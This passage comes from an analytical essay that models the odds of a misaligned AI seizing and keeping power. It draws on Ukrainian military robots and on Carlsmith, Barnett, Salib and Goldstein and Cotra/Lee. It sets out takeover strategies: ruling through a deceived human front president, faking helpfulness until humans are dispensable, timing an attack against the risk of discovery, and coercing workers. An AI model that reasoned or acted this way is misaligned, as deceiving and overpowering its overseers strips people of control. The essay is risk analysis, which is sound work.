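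Even the sceptic's argument includes an exception for an owner willing to kill or drive out the population. Human rulers have reasons not to do this. Their soldiers may refuse, they usually want people to tax and employ, foreign governments may intervene, and some rulers would be horrified by the idea. A misaligned AI with its own robots would not need human soldiers, and it might not need human labour or care whether people lived. It would be more like the English settlers in North America, who wanted the land, than the Spaniards in Mexico, who lived off native labour.

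A misaligned AI would still have reasons not to kill people. People who expect to die anyway have nothing to lose by fighting, and an AI that needed human technicians would harm itself by killing them. But the second reason would last only as long as the AI needed them. The sceptic's argument is therefore more reassuring about human tyrants than about an AI that could do without people.

### What still needs people in late 2026

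Ukraine has probably gone furthest in using ground robots in war. *Ukraine's ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026) gives official figures of 7,511 supply and evacuation missions in January and 25,143 in August. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Robotic Army Is Growing Fast* cites a later defence ministry count that put the year's total at more than 203,000.

Most of these robots are used for transport. Bidochko (2026) reports in *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* that in the 3rd Assault Brigade, about 95 percent of robot tasks are supply or evacuation and 2 percent are combat. The brigade's monthly robot deliveries rose from 30 tons in January 2025 to 300 tons a year later, and it says robots now carry out all its battlefield evacuations. Mines, drones and lost radio links often destroy robots. In one rescue, Russian forces destroyed six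 before a seventh brought a trapped soldier back.

Armed robots have also fought without soldiers beside them. In July 2026 an uncrewed boat landed a robot with a machine gun and AI-assisted targeting on a Russian-held spit of land, where the robot engaged targets. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) describes a larger attack that Russian drones defeated. Axe doesn't think the defeat will matter much, because Ukraine is building tens of thousands of ground robots.

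Operations described as "without soldiers" usually still involve soldiers somewhere else, since people steer most ground robots. An operator in a bunker can refuse an order just as a rifleman can, though he may be less likely to because he is safer and can't see his target's face. Arendt thought weapons become more inhuman as the distance between opponents grows.

Military robots have begun to drive themselves. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*, reports that a robot drove almost 20 kilometres by itself along a route that troops had scanned in advance, while its crew watched for mines and drones. Katola (2026), in *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route*, cites the maker's claim that AI drove its robots on that route. Following a route is much easier than deciding whom to shoot, and neither case shows that a robot army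 could operate without people.

*‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) describes how Ukraine turned to robots because it was short of infantry. It did not do so because its soldiers might refuse orders, but a ruler who worried about refusals could use the same machines.

The United States is moving in this direction too. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and two months later a Pentagon memo set deadlines for it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A congressional watchdog found that the Pentagon's AI weapons projects don't always follow the department's own AI guidelines (NPR, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). Officials and experts also disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon (Tan, 2026, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous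 Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*), which makes it harder to write a rule requiring a person who can say no.

AI needs human help least in hacking. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos, a model that its developer, Anthropic, considered too dangerous for public release. The institute found that Mythos could carry out multi-stage attacks and find and exploit vulnerabilities by itself. An attacker with this ability could do a great deal without recruiting anyone. This ability becomes more useful as armies deploy more machines, because a hacker can take control of a robot but not of a soldier.

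Drago and Laine thought in 2025 that robots able to do physical work were further away than AI that could do most office work. Human engineers and technicians still run the factories that make advanced chips, and human crews build data centres and repair power lines.

| Work | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Breaking into computer networks | AI can discover and exploit vulnerabilities by itself |
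| Watching the public | Software does much of the watching, and people make the arrests |
| Office work | AI does a growing share |
| Supplying front-line troops | Robots do most of it in some Ukrainian units, usually with people steering |
| Fighting and holding ground | Mostly people, with some armed robots |
| Making chips, generating power, building and repairing | Mostly people, using machines |

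### Why the order matters

Using machines to suppress resistance, replace workers or replace enforcers would each end a ruler's dependence on a different group of people, and the ability to do one may come years before the ability to do another.

Automation is furthest along in suppression. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (Barez, Friend and colleagues, 2025) describes face recognition across whole cities, software that removes social media posts in real time, and systems that try to predict crimes. It argues that these tools already strengthen authoritarian governments. In Kuran's terms, the tools make it riskier to be among the first to protest and harder to learn how many others would join. *Artificial Intelligence and Total Domination* (Berkowitz, 2022) connects Arendt's robot soldiers with a similar warning from the financier George Soros.

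Software can also watch the enforcers, taking over much of the work of the 400 supervisors in the earlier example. If an officer complains to a friend, the ruler may know by evening. But somebody still has to arrest that officer, and if enough officers refuse at the same time, nobody will. Surveillance therefore makes it easier to rule people who don't believe in the ruler, but he still depends on what his officers expect each other to do.

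If machines replaced most workers before they replaced soldiers, the public would lose the power to strike and the army would gain influence. Soldiers would be among the last people the ruler needed, and could demand a great deal for their loyalty, as the Praetorians did from Roman emperors. Ordinary people would have to hope that the soldiers sympathized with them.

If machines replaced soldiers before they replaced workers, the ruler could break any strike by force but would still need the strikers to go back to work. Occupied France suggests that a ruler can get a lot of work out of people this way for several years, especially if they depend on him for food and fuel. He would have to keep them alive and fairly healthy, and skilled workers could do damage that armed robots might not detect.

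In late 2026, a misaligned AI would need people mainly for physical work. It could hack, plan and write messages without them, but they would still have to make its chips, keep its power on and replace its broken parts. Those people would not have to consider it their rightful ruler, or even know that they were working for it, since a technician at a power station keeps the turbines running regardless of who owns the company.

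## What each position implies for the odds of an AI takeover

Suppose an AI has seized power and controls the computers it runs on, the main communication networks and enough weapons that nobody can remove it in the short term. If it depends on people, they may still be able to bring it down by refusing to work for it.

Let *h* be the chance that the AI still needs human cooperation, for example to run power stations and make chips. Let *a* be the chance that it can get this cooperation through fear, payment or deception. Let *m* be the chance that, if those fail, it can manufacture legitimacy, as juntas try to do with courts and elections. The chance that it holds power, given that it has seized it, is then

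(1 − *h*) + *h*[*a* + (1 − *a*)*m*]

People who think force and money are enough (the coercion view) will put *a* high, say at 0.8. People who think every ruler needs to be accepted as rightful (the acceptance view) will put it low, say at 0.1. If both put *m* at 0.3, the part in square brackets is 0.86 on the coercion view and 0.37 on the acceptance view.

| Chance that the AI needs people (*h*) | Chance it holds power, coercion view | Chance it holds power, acceptance view |
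|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. For any values of *a* and *m*, though, the gap between the two views is proportional to *h*. Here it is 0.49 times *h*. The more likely the AI is to need people, the more the dispute about legitimacy affects the odds.

The acceptance view also makes the odds depend heavily on how persuasive the AI is. With *h* at 0.9, raising *m* from 0.3 to 0.9 raises the chance of holding power from 0.43 to 0.92 on the acceptance view, but only from 0.87 to 0.98 on the coercion view. An AI much better at propaganda than any human government might therefore win the legitimacy it needs. But *m* applies only after fear, payment and deception have failed, and people who have just caught the AI lying may be hard to persuade.

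The formula leaves out some ways of losing power. An AI that needs nobody could still lose a war to people or to another AI, so 1 − *h* slightly overstates its chance of keeping power.

### An AI that needs almost nobody

In "We'd Lose", the sixth chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe how an AI vastly more capable than people could beat humanity in a fight. Both men work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to MIRI's *The Problem*, the institute's research scientists expect an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade.

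One hopeful reply is that AIs would need laws and property rights to deal with each other, and that these would protect people too. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the book's online supplement, disputes this. There may be only one dominant AI, or several might jointly build a successor that represents all their goals. Even if many AIs respected each other's property, they could exclude humans, just as people do business with a farmer even though he takes his hens' eggs. AIs might also be able to inspect each other's minds for trustworthiness, which people could not do.

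Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and control of all the big decisions, which the mice make by running across a board with options written on it. They predict that the human residents would soon hold nearly all the power, though they can't say when or how. The mice's perfect legal title to the city is useless to them unless the humans choose to respect it.

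The analogy fits an AI for which *h* is close to zero, because the humans in the city don't need the mice to do any work. An AI that seized power in 2026 would need a great deal of human work. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree widely about how soon that could change. Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, thinks it more likely than not that within ten years AI systems will be able to maintain themselves and keep growing without any human labour. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, gives this less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens.

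Lee expects physical obstacles to cause most of the delay. Robots' hands are much worse than people's, and a robot that breaks down every week isn't worth having. He also points to knowledge that nobody has written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies have good reason to train AI on this kind of work, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could learn the rest by trial and error. It might also skip robots by inventing tiny machines that copy themselves.

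The length of this period matters even if legitimacy doesn't. Suppose the AI has a 95 percent chance each year of keeping enough people at work. It would have about a 60 percent chance of getting through ten years, but only an 8 percent chance of getting through fifty. The yearly risk would probably change, since the AI would be building robots as fast as it could and might get better at managing people. Still, the AI's prospects could depend as much on whether Cotra or Lee is right about the length of this period as on whether the coercion or the acceptance view is correct.

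The odds also depend on how many people the AI needs. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions. If that fell to thousands or hundreds, she says, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough. A thousand people is about one in every eight million people worldwide, and almost any cause can find that many supporters. The acceptance view would then be nearly irrelevant, because the AI could succeed even if everyone else considered it illegitimate.

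Lee doubts that a thousand would be enough. If a mine in Chile needs a person for the 1 percent of the work that its robots can't handle, that person has to be in Chile, and there are similar jobs all over the world. But he thinks an AI could run a society through people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them. He hopes that people wouldn't put up with it. The coercion view gives less reason for that hope, since people who depended on the AI for food might well obey it.

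### An AI that could fail

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, argues in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024) that the classic case for expecting an AI takeover relies heavily on the assumption that a vastly superior AI could attempt one with little risk of failing.

In his framework, an AI will rationally try to take over only if it can make and carry out plans, cares about outcomes far enough in the future for power to be useful, and has incentives that favour the attempt overall. Those incentives depend on how good its best peaceful option is, how much it would value ruling, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to take over, how likely it is to succeed, and how bad failure would be.

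If success is nearly certain and there are many routes to it, most of this no longer matters. The AI can ignore the risk of failure and choose a route that avoids whatever it dislikes doing, so even a slight preference for ruling is enough to motivate a takeover. Carlsmith takes an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI whose task is to make one paperclip takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. The attempt would be much less appealing if it carried even a 1 percent risk that people would shut the AI down and destroy the paperclip.

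Legitimacy affects this calculation by changing the chance of success. Suppose an AI values lasting rule at 100 and failure at 0, and has an 80 percent chance of seizing power. With *h* at 0.9, its chance of both seizing and holding power is 70 percent on the coercion view and 35 percent on the acceptance view, so an attempt is worth 70 or 35 to it. If its best peaceful option is worth 50, it will attempt a takeover only if the coercion view is right. If that option is worth 20, it will make the attempt whichever view is right.

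Whether the AI is deterred depends on its own opinion about politics, which may be wrong. An AI that wrongly held the coercion view might do terrible damage attempting a takeover that was likely to collapse. Another AI might leave people alone when it could have ruled them, because it wrongly held the acceptance view.

Legitimacy can also affect how much the AI would value ruling. Carlsmith points out that someone who would like to be handed a flourishing kingdom may not want it if he has to destroy it with nuclear weapons first. Similarly, an AI that wanted a working economy would gain less by ruling people who sabotaged that economy, though an AI that wanted only land and sunlight would not have this problem.

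In a later essay, Carlsmith says that a superintelligent AI could plausibly gain an overwhelming advantage, especially if AI improves very fast, but that this isn't inevitable. Other AIs nearly as capable would already exist, and some would be working to keep it in check. This protection would fail if those AIs joined it or stopped working for people. The AI would then need the acceptance of other AIs. It might rule without any legitimacy among humans if the systems that ran the factories and flew the drones cooperated with it.

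### Whether an AI would do better by getting rich

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argues that a misaligned AI might not want to take over even if it could. Responding to Carlsmith's framework, he suggests that an AI that wanted paperclips could campaign for the right to own its labour, sell its services and buy an enormous number of paperclips. To take over violently, it would have to fund a war, risk being destroyed, and fight everyone whose plans it threatened, including other AIs. He expects any future war for control of the world to be between mixed coalitions of humans and AIs.

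Barnett says this is different from arguing that a takeover would be hard. As humans become weaker relative to AI, a war against them becomes easier, but the AI also gains less from winning it, because weak humans can't prevent it from getting what it wants by trade. He also thinks the usual argument for expecting a takeover implies that violent seizures of power among humans should be much more common than they are, since most people live among others who don't share their values and could overpower them.

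He argues that legitimacy is useful to an AI but not necessary. An AI that acquires a mine lawfully can rely on courts and police to protect the mine and on workers to show up, while an AI that seizes it has to provide the protection and labor itself.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, formalize the argument, but they don't think the peaceful option exists yet. The law treats an AI as its developer's property, so it can't own anything or enforce a contract. If its goals overlap 40 percent with the developer's and a replacement's would overlap 80 percent, the developer has a strong reason to switch it off. An AI that expects this has little to lose by attacking, and people who expect an attack have reason to strike first. Each side does best by disabling the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. In Carlsmith's terms, the AI's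 best peaceful option is worth almost nothing, so lacking legitimacy would barely deter it.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages. Each side could then expect a long series of profitable trades, which a war would end. Peace would become stable, but so would mutual attack, since neither side would want to be peaceful if it expected the other to strike. They think the law could help both sides settle on peace by showing each what to expect. People and AIs would have to expect each other to follow the law, but they wouldn't have to revere it.

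They illustrate the losses from conflict with a war that destroys 20 percent of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40 percent from fighting, so both would prefer an even split. If the AI instead had a 99 percent chance of winning and the war destroyed only 1 percent of resources, it could expect about 98 percent. Both sides would still do better with a bargain than a war, but people could demand only about 2 percent. They would also have to trust the AI to keep the bargain as it grew stronger. Salib and Goldstein say that nobody would be left to sue if one side broke a promise not to destroy the other.

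Trade also requires people to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein describe an AI that wants to find prime numbers and is better than people at everything, including looking after its own computers. If it is short of chips, it may still hire people to look after the computers so that it can use its chips for mathematics. But if it is short of energy, it would rather "let humans starve in the dark" than use energy to feed them.

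Yudkowsky criticizes this sort of reassurance in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024). The law of comparative advantage shows that a country can gain by trading with another that is worse at producing everything, but not that the stronger party will keep the weaker one alive. Horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but people sent them to glue factories.

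*AGI & War* objects to using today's world as evidence. War is wasteful now because people produce most of what is valuable, so killing them destroys most of what a conqueror could gain. If machines did that work, a conqueror could kill the people and still gain what is valuable.

These replies are strong if the AI is vastly superior to people and supporting them only uses up its resources. They are weaker if the AI needs millions of workers, which is the case Barnett's argument fits best. His argument and the acceptance view therefore both imply the most protection against a takeover while *h* is high, and would imply less as machines replaced people.

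### Human allies and a human front

An AI with modest advantages would need human help even to seize power. It could recruit allies openly, as the conquistadors did, by offering each group help against its rivals. Its allies would have to believe its promises, but not that it had a right to rule. In Myerson's account, supporters follow a leader who has a reputation for rewarding them, but an AI's allies would know that it might soon not need them.

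The AI could also rule through someone people already accept. Suppose a president relies on the AI for his briefings, speeches and appointments, and it uses them to steer him. The soldiers obey the president, whose right to command they recognize. They don't accept the AI as their ruler, because they don't know it is ruling them.

The acceptance view offers less protection than it seems to if an AI can rule through a human front, such as a president. The low value of *a* on that view applies to an AI that rules openly. If a front raised *a* from 0.1 to 0.6, with *h* at 0.9, the chance of holding power would rise from 0.43 to 0.75. People who think rulers need legitimacy can accept this, since on their view the president still needs legitimacy and the AI relies on his.

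Using a president as a front has its own weaknesses. The president may die, lose an election or stop taking the AI's advice. The AI also has to hide its role from people who work with the president every day, and if they expose it, the public will be much harder to deceive or persuade.

If the president is pursuing his own goals and the AI is carrying them out, this is an AI-enabled coup rather than an AI takeover. His office gives him a legitimacy that an AI would lack, so the acceptance view is less reassuring in this case. It could be very hard for outsiders to tell whether the president was using the AI or the AI was using him.

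### An AI that people trusted

An AI might also gain power without seizing it. In March 2025 the economics blog Marginal Revolution quoted a Reddit user's scenario in *Should OneQuadrillionOwls be worried?*, in which AI "acquires power by being effective and winning trust". Some people come to fear the AI's growing control and come into conflict with a government that is partly human and partly AI. They may reject that government because of what it is, however well it governs, and it has to decide what to do about people trying to undermine it.

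In this case, we can read the formula as the chance that the AI keeps power people have given it. Both views suggest it probably would keep that power, because it already has the cooperation it needs and many people believe it should be in charge. It also avoids most of the obstacles an AI would face if it seized power openly.

A few thousand objectors who run the power grid may threaten the AI more than a few million scattered across the world. If the AI locks up its critics, people who trusted it as a helpful administrator may stop trusting it. A long blackout could also destroy trust that rests on good results. The AI would be safer if people believed it ought to rule even when it failed.

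If people willingly give power to an AI they trust, that might not count as an AI takeover, which happens against human wishes. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) distinguishes several ways people could lose power to AI. AI systems could dominate people by exercising illegitimate power over them, leave them unable to build good lives, or take away humanity's influence over how civilization develops. Bales means moral legitimacy, and gives the example of a basketball coach whose power over the players doesn't disempower them, because they agree to it and it serves their interests. A trusted AI could have this kind of legitimate power over people's daily lives and still leave humanity with no say in its future.

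Barnett concedes that his argument doesn't cover a peaceful handover. Another commenter on Carlsmith's framework suggested that AIs might invent an ideology so compelling that people would voluntarily starve to feed the robot economy. Those AIs would have great legitimacy in the factual sense. The commenter also imagined AIs bribing politicians to legalize heat pollution, then covering the ocean floor with factories that boiled the seas. Barnett thought such examples were extreme and said he would call the second one violent and unlawful. But they show that an AI could do people enormous harm while following the law, or even while people believed in its right to rule.

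The risk is greater if a misaligned AI is only pretending to be helpful. It would have good reason to govern well as long as it needed people, so its good record would be weak evidence of what it would do afterwards.

### Deterred, defeated or delayed

If an AI needs people's acceptance to take and hold power, a takeover could be slower and harder to notice. An AI that expected people to reject it could wait while they built more robots and gave it more responsibility. By the time it acted, it might need hardly anyone's cooperation.

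Suppose that over ten years *h* falls from 0.9 to 0.1. On the acceptance view, the AI's chance of holding power rises from 0.43 to 0.94. If there is a 5 percent chance each year that its developer discovers its goals or replaces it, it has a 60 percent chance of surviving the wait. Its overall chance is then 56 percent, so waiting is better than acting at once. At 10 percent a year, its overall chance falls to 33 percent, and acting at once is better. The break-even point is a little over 7 percent. (This assumes that it would be equally good at seizing power on either date.)

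On the coercion view, the AI has an 87 percent chance of taking over if it acts today, and waiting lowers that to 59 percent even at the lower risk of discovery. This view therefore suggests that a capable misaligned AI would act early, while the acceptance view suggests that it might behave well for years.

If the acceptance view is right, a long period without a takeover attempt is weaker evidence that AIs are harmless. Better detection and quick replacement of old models make waiting riskier for an AI, which could push it into a desperate early attempt. That would probably still be better for people than a later attempt, because it is more likely to fail and would warn everyone. Giving the AI rights, as Salib and Goldstein propose, would offer it a better peaceful option and so a reason not to attempt a takeover at all. But they admit that rights may only delay a conflict until the AI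 is strong enough to win it.

Delay is useful if people use the time well. Carlsmith thinks AIs that can't yet take over easily could help with alignment research, computer security and the control of later systems. But if people spend those years handing machines the work that makes *h* high, they give up the protection that caused the delay.

Workers could also defeat an AI that had already taken power by refusing to cooperate, but they would have to act together while it watched their messages and perhaps controlled their food and electricity. Even if they won, they might not recover what they had lost. A junta that falls after a year usually leaves most of its subjects alive, but an AI that was losing control might not.

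### What forecasters say

Forecasters disagree by far more than the dispute over legitimacy could explain. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collects several well-known estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe:

| Person | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% |
| Elon Musk | about 20% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, neural network pioneer | 10–20% |
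| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | much less likely than a nuclear holocaust |

Hinton says anyone who gives such numbers is making a wild guess. The figures are also for doom or catastrophe rather than takeover, so they could include a disaster that people caused with AI and leave out a takeover that harmed nobody.

Salib and Goldstein report a survey that comes closer to the question. In 2023, thousands of AI researchers estimated a chance of about 19 percent that people would lose control of advanced AI, causing human extinction or something similarly bad. The survey predates the dramatic advances that Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes over the past year in AI's ability to act by itself, hack and speed up AI research. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI and had long expected a gradual and safe transition, warned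 of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) does not report a numerical estimate from him.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, based on a survey in May and June 2026, found that both experts and people with strong forecasting records put the chance of AI causing a seriously harmful event by 2050 above 50 percent. Such an event could happen without an AI seeking power.

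None of these estimates gives a separate probability that people would accept an AI's rule, and none appears to rest on legitimacy. Barnett's estimate comes closest to doing so. Before the advances of the past year, he put the chance of a catastrophic takeover within about 50 years at perhaps 10 percent, largely because he expected AIs to compete with each other and to gain more from law and trade than from a takeover.

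Suppose someone estimates a 15 percent chance that an AI will seize power, without considering whether it could keep it. With *h* at 0.9, the chance that it seizes and holds power is about 13 percent on the coercion view and 6.5 percent on the acceptance view. With *h* at 0.1, the chances are 15 and 14 percent, respectively. With these inputs, the need for legitimacy would at most roughly halve the estimate, unless it also deterred the AI from trying. If the 15 percent already accounts for the AI later losing power, no discount is needed.

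The discount doesn't apply to AI-enabled coups either. Both *a* and *m* would probably be higher for a president or general than for an AI, so a human leader's chances need a separate estimate. Evidence that people would refuse to obey an AI is little reason to think they would refuse to obey a human leader.
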